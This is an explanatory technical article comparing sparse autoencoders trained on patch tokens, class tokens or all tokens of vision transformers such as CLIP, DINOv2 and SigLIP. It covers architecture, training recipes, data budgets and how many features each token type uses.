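# Patch-token versus class-token sparse autoencoders on vision transformers

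## What are patch tokens, the class token and a sparse autoencoder?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector called a patch token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Many vision transformers also carry an extra vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any square and is meant to summarise the whole image. A sparse autoencoder is a much simpler network that researchers train on the internal vectors of a finished model. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as fur or lettering.

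Anyone training a sparse autoencoder on a vision transformer must choose which vectors to train it on. Training on patch tokens produces a patch dictionary, training on class tokens produces a class-token dictionary, and training on both produces an all-token dictionary. The choice affects which features the autoencoder finds, whether they can be located in the image, and how large the reconstruction error appears. Most of the published evidence comes from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. Some comes from DINO, a family of Meta models that learn from images without labels, and from SigLIP, a similar model to CLIP from Google.

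### From an image to a row of tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. If P is 32, a colour patch holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. One learned matrix, E, maps each patch's numbers to a vector of D dimensions, and D stays the same through every layer (768 in the "Base" size, 1,024 in "Large"). At this point, each vector depends only on the pixels in its own patch.

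Nothing in that vector shows where the square came from, so the network adds a learned position vector, a different one for each place in the sequence. Before training, these position vectors carry no information about rows and columns, and the network has to learn the two-dimensional layout from data. The class token is one more learned vector, identical for every image at the start, which goes at the front of the row and receives a position vector too. The input to the first layer is then

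$$z^0 = [\,x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_NE\,] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

with N + 1 rows. The CLIP encoders that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained follow this recipe closely, with one extra normalisation step after the position vectors. Their names give the size and the patch width, so B/32 is a Base model with 32-pixel patches.

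| CLIP encoder | Image side (pixels) | Patch grid | Patch tokens | Total with class token | Dimensions per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 224 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 50 | 768 |
| B/16 | 224 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 197 | 768 |
| L/14 | 224 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 257 | 1,024 |
| L/14 at 336 pixels | 336 | 24 × 24 | 576 | 577 | 1,024 |

One image therefore supplies a single training vector for a class-token dictionary and as many as 576 for a patch dictionary.

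Each layer has two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) then works on each token by itself. Both add their output to what the token already held:

$$\hat z^{\,l} = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z^{l-1})) + z^{l-1}, \qquad z^{l} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\hat z^{\,l})) + \hat z^{\,l}$$

Here MSA is multi-head self-attention and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream, and most dictionaries in this literature are trained on vectors from it. The MLP and layer normalisation process each token separately, so only attention moves information between positions. The class token starts with the same value for every image, so all its information about a particular image comes through attention.

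An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own weights. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, separate two jobs within a head. The attention weights set how much flows from one token to another, say from a patch showing an apple to the class token, while a second matrix fixes what the head copies, say the redness. In the notation of Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, which leaves out the normalisation for simplicity, the class token receives from layer l

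$$\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

where h runs over the heads, i runs over the tokens (the class token itself is number 0), and the weights α of each head sum to one. The class token's update is a weighted sum over places in the image.

Patch tokens also attend to one another and to the class token, so a patch token deep in the network mixes information from its own square of the image with information from other tokens. A few patch tokens, outliers with unusually large norms, seem to carry mainly information about the whole image. A feature firing on a patch token deep in the network is therefore weaker evidence about the pixels in that square than it would be at the input.

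### Which tokens reach the output

CLIP learns from 400 million pairs of images and captions. Training pulls the vector for an image towards the vector for its own caption and pushes it away from the vectors for the other captions in the batch. The image vector is a linear projection of the class token after the last layer. Patch tokens that enter the last layer affect the image vector because the class token attends to them there, but the patch tokens that the layer outputs are not used.

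A patch dictionary trained on the output of CLIP's last layer describes vectors that the model never uses. The last MLP processes the patches, but training adjusted its weights only for their effect on the class token. A patch dictionary trained on the previous layer's output doesn't have this problem.

In OpenCLIP models, which are open re-implementations of CLIP, most of what the image vector directly contains arrives in the class token during the last four attention layers. Gandelsman and colleagues measured this by replacing a component's direct contribution to the image vector with its average over the ImageNet validation set. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs at once lowered the L/14 model's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. Replacing those of every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but including those four reduced accuracy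 drastically. The measurement covers only direct contributions, and earlier layers still shape the patch tokens from which the late layers read. But a class-token dictionary trained halfway up the network is fitted to vectors that have not yet received most of this content.

According to Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, the original DINO, like CLIP, applies its training loss only to the class token, and its good patch features are a by-product. Its successors DINOv2 and DINOv3 train both kinds of token, with separate losses. In *DINOv2* (2023), a student network's class token has to match a teacher network's class token for a different crop of the same image. The student also sees images with some patches masked out, and its patch tokens at the masked positions have to match the teacher's. DINOv2's final patch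 tokens are therefore a trained output of the model, unlike CLIP's.

SigLIP has no class token. Its position table has 256 entries, one for each patch in a 16 × 16 grid. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention-pooling head that combines the patch tokens into one image vector after the last layer, so every final patch token can influence the output. SigLIP can't have a class-token dictionary, and the nearest equivalent is a dictionary trained on this pooled vector. SigLIP 2 also adds a loss on individual masked patches during the last fifth of training.

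In models with a class token, the same weights process class and patch tokens, but the two kinds of vectors look different. Marouani and colleagues found that the normalisation just before attention brings the similarity between class and patch tokens close to zero, or below it, while patches stay similar to one another. They also found that some dimensions take large values in only one kind of token, and that fewer dimensions are shared deeper in the network. They measured DINOv2 and a supervised model, DeiT-III, so the separation may be stronger or weaker in CLIP. If CLIP behaves similarly, an all-token dictionary has to represent two rather separate groups of vectors.

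### The sparse autoencoder

Individual coordinates of these vectors are hard to interpret because one coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has coordinates, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate them by representing each vector with only a few directions from a set much larger than the number of dimensions.

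It has two layers. In the form that Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, use, an activation vector v of d dimensions goes through an encoder, which produces q numbers, and a decoder, which turns them back into d dimensions:

$$f(v) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} f(v) + b$$

Training minimises the squared error ‖v − v̂‖². The vector b is a learned bias that both halves share, and σ is the step that enforces sparsity. Each row of the decoder matrix is one direction of the dictionary, and the matching entry of f(v) is that feature's activation. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, write the same thing as a sum with the leftover made explicit:

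$$v = \sum_{j} f_j(v)\, n_j + b + \varepsilon(v)$$

where each direction nⱼ has length one and ε(v) is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. The autoencoder sees one token at a time and receives no information about neighbouring patches, so anything it finds about layout or context must already be in the vector.

The ratio q/d is the expansion factor. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that includes more than 80 trained autoencoders, uses a factor of 64, so a Base model's 768 dimensions become 49,152 features. Ro and colleagues use a factor of 32, which gives 24,576 features for CLIP B/16.

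Later sections refer to three ways of enforcing sparsity. The oldest sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function) and adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the activations. The number of active features can then vary from token to token, and λ controls only the overall level. TopK drops the penalty and keeps the k largest activations of each token. BatchTopK, which Ro and colleagues use with k = 30, keeps the n × k largest activations in a batch of n tokens, so the number kept per token varies but averages k.

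A three-dimensional example shows how they differ. The dictionary holds six directions, the three axes and their opposites (an expansion factor of 2), and the encoder uses the same directions. If v − b = (3, 2, −0.5), the encoder's raw outputs are 3, 2 and −0.5 for the axes and −3, −2 and 0.5 for their opposites.

- TopK with k = 2 keeps the 3 and the 2. The reconstruction is b + (3, 2, 0) and the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25.
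- ReLU without a penalty keeps 3, 2 and 0.5, and the reconstruction is exact. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2, the activations that minimise the loss are 2.9, 1.9 and 0.4. Every one of them shrinks by λ/2, and the squared error is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03.
- For BatchTopK with k = 2, add a second token with v − b = (6, 5, 4). The batch may keep four activations, and the four largest are 6, 5, 4 and 3. The second token gets three of them. The first keeps only its 3, and its squared error rises from 0.25 to 4.25.

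That last effect matters when a batch mixes class and patch tokens, because the token type with larger activations will take more of the shared budget.

L0 is the number of features active on one token. For the first token, it is two under TopK, three under ReLU and one under BatchTopK. Papers normally report an average over many tokens. With a ReLU autoencoder, L0 depends on the data and on the coefficient λ, for which Joseph and colleagues tried values from 10⁻¹¹ to 1 in *Prisma*. With TopK, the experimenter fixes L0 beforehand, so comparing the L0 of two TopK dictionaries cannot show which kind of token needs more features.

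Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces. In its usual form it is

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert v-\bar v\rVert^2}$$

where both sums run over the evaluation tokens and v̄ is their mean. If b happens to equal that mean, the first token in the example lies at a squared distance of 13.25 from it, TopK misses 0.25, and the explained variance for that token alone is 98.1 per cent. The denominator depends on which tokens go into the evaluation. The same absolute error looks small among widely scattered vectors and large among vectors that sit close together. Nor does the figure show whether the missing part mattered to the model, for which researchers use a different measure, loss recovered, that puts the reconstruction back into the network.

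Some features of a trained dictionary are dead, meaning they never activate, while alive features activate on at least some of the evaluation data. Ro and colleagues reduce the share of dead features with a second loss. It reactivates the most promising of the features that have been inactive for a set number of training steps and trains them to reconstruct the error v − v̂ left by the other features. The number of alive features depends on the data used to count them, since a feature in an all-token dictionary can activate on patch tokens but never on class tokens.

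Several different dictionaries can fit the same data with low error and few dead features. Gentile and colleagues point to earlier work in which autoencoders trained on similar datasets produced entirely different dictionaries. They also point to features that fail to activate where they should because a narrower feature has absorbed the case. Some of the difference between a patch dictionary and a class-token dictionary could therefore be ordinary variation between training runs, and training each dictionary only once is not enough to separate that variation from the effect of token type.

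## How is a dictionary trained on class tokens, on patches, or on both?

To train a dictionary, researchers run a large set of images through a trained vision model, collect vectors at one layer, and fit the autoencoder to them. The procedure is the same for class-token, patch and all-token dictionaries, except for which tokens' vectors researchers collect. Published dictionaries also differ in model, layer, size and sparsity rule, so comparing two of them rarely isolates the effect of token choice.

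### Published recipes

Early work on CLIP used class tokens. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, took as their baseline a class-token dictionary that Hugo Fry trained on CLIP L/14 in 2024, with an expansion factor of 64 and an L1 coefficient of 0.00008. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, also trained most of their dictionaries on class tokens, taken from the 336-pixel L/14. They used layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 and the final projection, with expansion factors from 1 to 64. They compared plain BatchTopK with a "Matryoshka" version, in which nested groups of features, the largest being the whole dictionary, must each reconstruct the vector on their own. Their appendix adds dictionaries for SigLIP, which has no class token, so these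 must have been trained on other vectors.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) trained a more recent class-token dictionary in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, a study of how to give features text labels automatically. They used CLIP B/16 and MS-COCO, a dataset of photographs of everyday scenes. They scaled every vector to length one before training, so their dictionary represents a class token's direction but not its size.

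Ro and colleagues trained only on patch tokens, sampling four at random from each image. They covered three CLIP encoders and three sizes each of DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT-III, using the same expansion factor and k for every model.

Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE for their own analysis. Despite its name, it is an all-token dictionary, fitted to all 197 tokens of CLIP B/16. They kept most of Fry's settings, including the L1 coefficient. Ewington-Pitsos's *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* contains eight all-token dictionaries for different layers of an OpenCLIP L/14 model, trained on images from LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned web images. The release lists the expansion factor as 16, but it is 64, because the dictionaries have 65,536 features and the stream has 1,024 dimensions.

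| Dictionary | Tokens | Model and layer | Features | Sparsity rule | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues, main experiments | Class | CLIP L/14 at 336 pixels, four layers and the projection | Up to 65,536 | BatchTopK, k = 20 | ImageNet |
| Bouanani and colleagues | Class | CLIP B/16, last layer | 30,000 | TopK, k = 64 | MS-COCO |
| Ro and colleagues | Four patches per image | CLIP B/16 and both L/14 models, last layer | 24,576 or 32,768 | BatchTopK, k = 30 | ImageNet |
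| Pach and colleagues, steering | Two random tokens per image | CLIP L/14 at 336 pixels, layer 22 | 65,536 | BatchTopK, k = 20 | ImageNet |
| Lim and colleagues | All 197 | CLIP B/16, layer 11 of 12 | 49,152 | ReLU with L1 penalty | ImageNet |
| *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* | All 257 | OpenCLIP L/14, eight dictionaries | 65,536 | TopK, k = 32 | LAION-2B |

Two sets of dictionaries allow class-token and patch dictionaries to be compared on the same model. Joseph and colleagues' *Prisma* includes class-token, patch and all-token dictionaries for CLIP B/32. Lim and colleagues trained a class-token dictionary on B/16 with the same settings as PatchSAE. Even within each set, the dictionaries may have been trained on different numbers of vectors.

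### How many vectors a set of images supplies

Most of these dictionaries are trained on ImageNet, a labelled photo collection with about 1.28 million training images. A class-token dictionary gets one vector from each image. The table shows how many vectors one pass over the images provides, and how many training steps that allows with batches of 4,096 vectors.

| Vectors taken from each image | Vectors in one pass | Training steps |
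|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 1.28 million | 313 |
| Four patches | 5.12 million | 1,250 |
| All 49 patches of B/32 | 63 million | 15,300 |
| All 197 tokens of B/16 | 252 million | 61,600 |
| All 257 tokens of L/14 | 329 million | 80,300 |

Joseph and colleagues report training *Prisma*'s dictionaries for one epoch, or one pass over the images, with a 200-step warm-up in which the learning rate rises to its full value. For a B/32 patch dictionary, the warm-up is just over 1 per cent of training. If the class-token dictionaries followed the same schedule at this batch size, the warm-up took up almost two-thirds of their training, leaving only about 113 steps. A poor result from such a dictionary wouldn't show that class tokens are hard to represent, because the dictionary might have needed more training.

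Class-token dictionaries can avoid this by passing over the same images many times. Pach and colleagues trained every dictionary for 100,000 steps of 4,096 vectors. This comes to 410 million vectors, or about 320 passes over ImageNet's class tokens. Bouanani and colleagues trained for 30 epochs with batches of only 32. If each epoch covers all of the roughly 118,000 images in MS-COCO's 2017 training set, their dictionary was trained for about 111,000 steps, slightly more than Pach and colleagues used, but on only 3.5 million vectors, including repeats.

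Repetition gives the optimiser more steps without adding new images. A rough way to see how thin the supply is, is to count the distinct vectors on which an average feature activates. With N distinct training vectors, k active features per vector and q features in the dictionary, this is

$$\frac{N \times k}{q}$$

In the widest class-token dictionaries of Pach and colleagues, each feature activates on an average of about 390 training images (1.28 million × 20 / 65,536). For the MS-COCO dictionary, the average is about 250. Each all-token dictionary in *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* was trained on 1.2 billion vectors, and each feature activates on an average of nearly 590,000 of them. However, these vectors came from only 4.5 million images, so they include many near-repeats. Some features activate very often, so the rare ones have far fewer examples than these averages.

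With few training images per feature, a feature's direction may fit peculiarities of those images. This may be happening in the plain BatchTopK dictionaries that Pach and colleagues trained at layer 22. The average clarity score of their features rises from 0.14 to 0.21 as the expansion factor goes from 1 to 8, stays there at 16, and falls to 0.17 at 64. A shortage of images would explain the fall, but so would a dictionary that splits clear features into vaguer fragments. Pach and colleagues computed the score on images outside the training set, but they showed human judges images from the training set.

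The difference in the number of training vectors also complicates the comparison Lim and colleagues make between class-token and all-token training. They report training PatchSAE on 2,621,440 samples, which most likely means images. In that case, PatchSAE trained on about 516 million vectors, while a class-token dictionary given the same images trained on 2.6 million. If a sample means a single token, PatchSAE's data amounts to only about 13,300 images, which seems too few for the range of features they found.

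There is no perfectly fair way to match the two kinds of training. Using the same number of images gives the patch dictionary many times more vectors and steps, while using the same number of steps means training the class-token dictionary on the same vectors repeatedly. A convincing comparison would train both until their errors on held-out images stop falling, and report how much data each used.

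### Why take only a few patches from each image

Patches from one image have a lot in common, because neighbouring patches may show the same sky or coat and attention has already mixed information between them. A second patch from an image therefore usually adds less information than a patch from a new image.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and their standard formula gives a feel for the size of the effect. If m vectors from one image have an average correlation ρ, they are worth about

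$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent vectors for estimating an average. Take ρ = 0.3, purely as an illustration. Four patches are then worth 2.1 independent ones, and all 196 patches of a B/16 image are worth 3.3. Under this assumption, four patches supply almost two-thirds of the information for 2 per cent of the vectors. The formula concerns averages and a dictionary has to learn much more than an average, so it overstates the case for small samples.

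Storage is another reason to keep only a few tokens per image. Pach and colleagues extract their vectors before training begins. At two bytes per number, storing all 577 tokens of their 336-pixel model for every ImageNet image would take about 1.5 terabytes, while storing two tokens per image takes about 5 gigabytes.

Sampling patches is most likely to miss small, rare details. Suppose 500 training images contain a certain road sign, which fills one patch in each. A sample of four patches out of 196 will include the sign in about 10 of those images. Drawing new patches on every pass would recover most of the missing ones. A small sample that is drawn once and stored would never include them, so a patch dictionary trained on it may lack the local features that are the main reason to use patches.

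How the vectors are grouped into batches also matters. A batch of 4,096 class tokens covers 4,096 images. If patches are read in image order, a batch of the same size covers 84 images for B/32 and only 7 for L/14 at 336 pixels, so each training step would fit the dictionary to just a few images. The usual remedy is to hold vectors from many images in a buffer and draw each batch from it at random. Taking four patches per image, as Ro and colleagues do, spreads a batch of 4,096 over 1,024 images even without a buffer.

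### The class token in mixed training

An all-token dictionary sees the class token of every image, but the class token is one vector among 50 for B/32, 197 for B/16 and 257 for L/14. Lim and colleagues average the loss over all tokens equally. For an image with N patches, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N+1}\,\ell_{\text{class}} + \frac{N}{N+1}\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{patch}}$$

where the first ℓ is the loss on the class token and the second is the average loss on a patch. Suppose the two start out equal. If the loss on the class token then doubles, the total rises by 2 per cent for B/32 and by 0.4 per cent for L/14. A dictionary could represent class tokens badly and still have an excellent overall score.

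The same weighting affects which features the dictionary learns. A feature that reduces the loss on one class token in a hundred lowers the total loss no more than a feature that gives the same reduction on a single patch in every hundredth image. A dictionary with room for only some of the useful features will usually learn those that serve patches. A dictionary with 50,000 or more features may have room for both kinds, so the weighting is a reason to check how well it handles class tokens but doesn't prove that it handles them badly.

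The number of class tokens used in training is separate from their weight. Each dictionary in *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* was trained on 4.5 million class tokens, more than three times the number from one pass over ImageNet. It is also easy to change the weight. Sampling the class token and four random patches from each image would make one training vector in five a class token. Alternatively, keeping all N patches and multiplying the class token's loss by N would give it the same weight as all the patches together.

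A mixed dictionary has a further difficulty with its learned bias b. In a class-token dictionary, b can settle near the average class token, and the features then only have to describe how each image differs from that average. PatchSAE uses a single b for every token. If b only had to be the best constant guess, it would be the weighted mean of the two groups:

$$b = \frac{\mu_{\text{class}} + N\mu_{\text{patch}}}{N+1}$$

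For L/14, if the average class token and the average patch lie 10 units apart, this b is 0.04 units from the patch average and 9.96 units from the class average. One or more features must make up the difference on every class token. Under TopK, each such feature always takes one of the class token's 32 places but carries no information about the particular image. Lim and colleagues start b at the geometric median of the training vectors, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The class tokens are too few to move this point much. Training can shift b afterwards, but the patches mostly determine where it goes. How much this matters for CLIP depends on the real distance between the two averages. Marouani and colleagues found a clear separation in DINOv2 and DeiT-III, which suggests that the distance in CLIP could be large.

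With an L1 penalty, sparsity also depends on the length of the vectors. If every centred vector v − b becomes c times as long, the squared error grows by c² but the penalty only by c. This is equivalent to dividing the coefficient λ by c, so longer vectors get a weaker penalty and can use more features. A single λ can therefore produce different sparsity on two kinds of token even if their content is equally complex. This matters for PatchSAE, whose coefficient comes from a class-token dictionary on a different CLIP model. On B/16, training on all tokens gave about six times as many active features per token as training on class tokens with the same coefficient, and differences in vector length may explain some of that gap.

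### How the intended use guides the choice

Pach and colleagues trained dictionaries on class tokens and on patches in the same paper. Their first aim was to measure whether a feature has one clear meaning. They used DINOv2, a separate model, to measure how similar any two images are. They then averaged that similarity over all pairs of images, weighting each pair by the product of the feature's activations on the two. A feature that activates strongly only on parrots scores high, and one that activates on both telephones and rulers scores low. The calculation needs one activation per image for each feature, which a class-token dictionary provides directly.

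Their second aim was to steer LLaVA, in which a language model answers questions about an image from CLIP's token vectors. For this they trained a new dictionary on two random tokens per image from layer 22. Nearly all of these are patches, since the class token is only one of an image's 577 tokens. They placed the autoencoder between CLIP and the language model and set one feature to a chosen value in every token. When they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem, raising a "pencil" feature step by step turned the poem into one about pencils.

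The paper gives no reason for the change, but it may be that LLaVA receives hundreds of token vectors for each image, and the autoencoder has to reconstruct all of them well enough for the language model to go on describing the picture. A dictionary trained only on class tokens would be working on vectors unlike any in its training data. The scores for clear meaning come from class-token dictionaries, while the steering results come from a dictionary trained on random tokens, so the scores don't establish that the steering dictionary's features are equally clear.

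A patch dictionary can also provide one number per image for each feature, but this requires choosing how to combine the patches. Lim and colleagues rank images by a feature's mean activation over the patches to find example images, and count the patches where its activation exceeds 0.2 to decide whether it is present in an image. Other researchers might take the maximum, and these methods can rank images differently. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one patch of the first image and 0.3 on 50 patches of the second. The first image has the higher maximum, but the second has the higher count (50 patches against 1) and the higher mean (its activations add up to 15 against 10). The maximum suits small objects, while the mean and the count favour textures and backgrounds.

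Answering questions about location requires training on patches, because the class token provides only one vector per image. Lim and colleagues wanted to show where in an image a feature is active, and Ro and colleagues wanted to measure how a feature's activations move when the crop shifts slightly. Bouanani and colleagues match features with text labels for whole images, so the class token is the simpler choice for them.

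A dictionary's purpose also limits which layer it can be trained on. CLIP's image vector depends only on the final class token, so Bouanani and colleagues can train on the last layer's output. A patch dictionary meant to explain that vector has to be trained on an earlier layer, as PatchSAE is. Ro and colleagues' last-layer dictionaries can show what CLIP's final patch tokens contain, but not how patches affect its output.

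## How many features does each kind of token use?

In CLIP B/32, the class token uses few features in the first layers and many in the last, while patch tokens use many throughout. *Prisma*'s ReLU dictionaries show this best because they let the number of active features vary freely from token to token. *Prisma* numbers the model's twelve layers from 0 to 11. Each dictionary covers the residual stream at the end of a layer, so "layer 0" already includes one round of attention.

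In the all-token dictionaries, the class token's L0 rises from about 40 at layer 0 to 1,189 at layer 11. The average over all 50 tokens is above 1,100 at nearly every layer, and since 49 of the 50 are patches, this is almost the same as the patch average. The layer 2 dictionary had a different penalty, so its L0 isn't comparable with the rest.

In the ReLU class-token dictionaries, the share of features that are alive rises from about 4 per cent at layer 0 (roughly 2,000 of 49,152) to nearly 100 per cent by layer 11. In the patch dictionaries, the share falls in the late layers, though unevenly.

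Too little training could also leave features dead, but it doesn't explain the 4 per cent if the ReLU dictionaries were trained about as long as *Prisma*'s layer 9 TopK dictionary for class tokens. *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, the release page for that dictionary, lists 122.9 million training images, which is about 96 passes over ImageNet, or 30,000 steps. A single pass would give only about 300 steps.

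The number of features counted as alive also depends on the evaluation data. The release page lists no dead features for the layer 9 dictionary, while *Prisma*'s table gives 98.9 per cent alive, which leaves about 540 features inactive. Different evaluation data could explain the discrepancy. A typical feature in that dictionary activates on about one image in 2,000, so it has an 8 per cent chance of never activating in a sample of 5,000 images.

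### Why the early class token uses so few features

The class token starts with no information about the image, and attention adds it layer by layer.

1. At the input, the class token is a learned vector plus a position vector, and both are the same for every image. A class-token dictionary trained here would need no features at all, since its bias b could reproduce the vector exactly.
2. In the first attention layer, the class token receives a weighted average over the patches. Each patch so far depends only on its own pixels and position, so the average contains simple things such as colour and edges. Averaging also cancels much of the variation. With equal weights on 49 patches that vary independently, the average has 1/49 of the variance of a single patch. Patches from one image resemble each other, so the real reduction is smaller.
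3. The first MLP then works on this slightly varied class token. The result, at the end of layer 0, is the earliest class token for which *Prisma* reports an L0.
4. In later layers, the patches contain more context, and the class token can attend to different patches in different images. Its vectors become more varied, and the dictionary needs more features to describe them.

Small variation leads to few features because of the L1 penalty. A feature stays active only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so weak signals disappear. Joseph and colleagues also found that the class token has a low norm at layer 0, so the penalty could weigh more heavily on it than on the patches. Some of the 40 or so features active there may only correct for the shared bias b, which lies close to the patch average, rather than describe the image.

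DINOv2 shows a similar pattern. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU dictionaries at every layer and concluded that the early class-token representations "contain no information". This is strictly true only before the first attention layer. After that, a poor dictionary score shows only that the class token varies too little for the dictionary to pick up the variation at the chosen penalty.

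### How much the penalty matters

Joseph and colleagues also trained all-token dictionaries on the MLP outputs of layers 0 to 5, with several penalties. An MLP output is what one layer's MLP adds to the residual stream, so the L0 values aren't directly comparable with those above, but they show how L0 changes when the penalty is ten times weaker.

| Layer | All tokens, λ = 10⁻⁴ | Class token, λ = 10⁻⁴ | All tokens, λ = 10⁻⁵ | Class token, λ = 10⁻⁵ |
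|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 3 | 598 | 36 |
| 1 | 250 | 4 | 1,479 | 89 |
| 2 | 294 | 12 | 1,939 | 365 |
| 3 | 417 | 7 | 1,978 | 629 |
| 4 | 406 | 16 | 1,975 | 1,114 |
| 5 | 368 | 31 | 1,841 | 1,285 |

At layer 5, the class token uses about a twelfth as many features as the average token with the stronger penalty, and 70 per cent as many with the weaker one. It is below the average in every row, so the direction of the difference is reliable for these layers, but its size depends heavily on λ. Joseph and colleagues put the class token's change from sparse to rich at around layers 6 and 7 of the residual stream, and that depth probably depends on λ too.

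The sparsity penalty λ also explains why two papers by largely the same team report different numbers of active features per patch. Joseph and colleagues give 300 to 700 in their steering paper, while *Prisma* gives 800 to 1,000 or more. At layer 8 of the residual stream, *Prisma*'s all-token dictionary has an L0 of 1,571 with λ = 10⁻⁵. Joseph (2024), in *CLIP-B-32 Sparse Autoencoder x64 vanilla*, lists another dictionary for the same layer with λ five times larger and an L0 of 511. At layer 9, *Prisma*'s dictionary has an L0 of 1,534, while the one Joseph released with λ ten times larger has an L0 of 122. The dictionaries with larger λ have larger reconstruction errors.

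Many of these values are higher than 768, the number of dimensions in the token's vector. A dictionary with an L0 of 1,571 describes each token with about twice as many numbers as the model uses. The description is still sparse, since only 3 per cent of the dictionary is active, but it isn't compact. It also uses more features than necessary, because for any fixed dictionary and L1 penalty, some combination of at most 768 features achieves the lowest possible loss on a given token. The encoder misses this combination because it computes every activation in a single step rather than searching for it.

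The number of active features is therefore a poor measure of how much information a token carries. Gytis Daujotas, who trained dictionaries on CLIP's final image vectors, reports in *Case study: Interpreting, manipulating, and controlling CLIP* (2024) that sparser dictionaries tend to have one generic feature for a subject, while less sparse ones have several for its finer details. The same cat could activate one feature in a sparser dictionary and five in a less sparse one.

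### Centre and border

Central patches activate more features than border patches. Joseph and colleagues averaged L0 at each position of the 7 × 7 grid and found this bias both at layer 0, where it could reflect the pixels, and at layer 11, after twelve rounds of attention. They suggest that the centre of an image contains denser information. This is plausible for ImageNet, where the subject is usually in the middle and the border is often sky, grass or wall.

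Results from a different CLIP model are consistent with this. The dictionaries in *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* use exactly 32 features for every token, so a more complex patch should have a larger error rather than more features. Central patches do have larger errors than outer ones, and the post also suggests that foreground objects are the reason.

If central patches have longer vectors on average, they would activate more features even when their content is no more complex. An L1 penalty is effectively weaker for longer vectors, and Joseph and colleagues connect the wide spread of patch L0 to tokens with high norms. Position could also matter independently of content, since each patch has its own position vector. Shifting photographs so that the subject lies at the edge would help to settle this. If the high L0 moves with the subject, the cause is the content of the image.

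Joseph and colleagues take the bias at layer 11 as a sign that the patches retain some spatial information. Central and border patches do still differ on average, but an average over many images can't show whether a late patch token still describes its own square of the image.

### Does information move from the patches to the class token?

Joseph and colleagues interpret these patterns as a division of labour, in which patches keep rich local features and the class token compresses them. The rising L0 of the class token and the falling share of alive patch features also suggest that information moves from the patches to the class token. The class token must get its information about the image from the patches, because the architecture gives it no other source, but the patches need not lose information in the process.

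When the class token attends to a patch, attention copies information from the patch into the class token's residual stream without changing the patch's own vector. So patches don't lose information just because the class token gathers it. If patches do lose information in late layers, something else must be the cause, such as later layers overwriting it.

The L0 figures don't show features moving from the patches to the class token either. If they were, patch L0 would fall with depth, but the all-token average stays above 1,100 at nearly every layer. The number of alive patch features does fall, but it counts features that appear anywhere in the evaluation data, while L0 counts those that appear on one token. If L0 also stays high in the patch dictionaries, late patches each use about as many features as earlier ones but draw them from a smaller pool. One would expect this if attention made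 patches more alike by spreading the same whole-image content among them.

Another possible cause at layer 11 is that CLIP's image vector doesn't depend on the patch tokens that the last layer outputs, so nothing in training kept their content varied. L0 alone can't substitute for a direct test of the transfer, which would replace the patch tokens at one layer with those from another image and measure how much the class token changes in later layers.

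### Comparison with language models

Sparse autoencoders on language models usually have a much lower L0. Joseph and colleagues compared their CLIP dictionaries with published ones for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which also has 768 dimensions per token. GPT-2's tokens average 20 to 50 active features. The paper reports 3 to 14 times as many for CLIP patches, although its own ranges (300 to 700 against 20 to 50) imply 6 to 35 times. In early layers, the class token's number of active features is close to GPT-2's, but probably only because the class token has little to encode there.

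Part of the gap may come from the data. Before the first layer, a GPT-2 token is one of about 50,000 vocabulary entries plus a position, and identifying the entry takes less than 16 bits. A B/32 patch starts as 3,072 pixel values. Neighbouring pixels are very similar, so a patch holds much less information than 3,072 independent values would, but it can still show several objects, textures and colours at once. Many visual properties, such as brightness and the angle of an edge, also vary continuously, and a dictionary may need several features to cover the range of one property.

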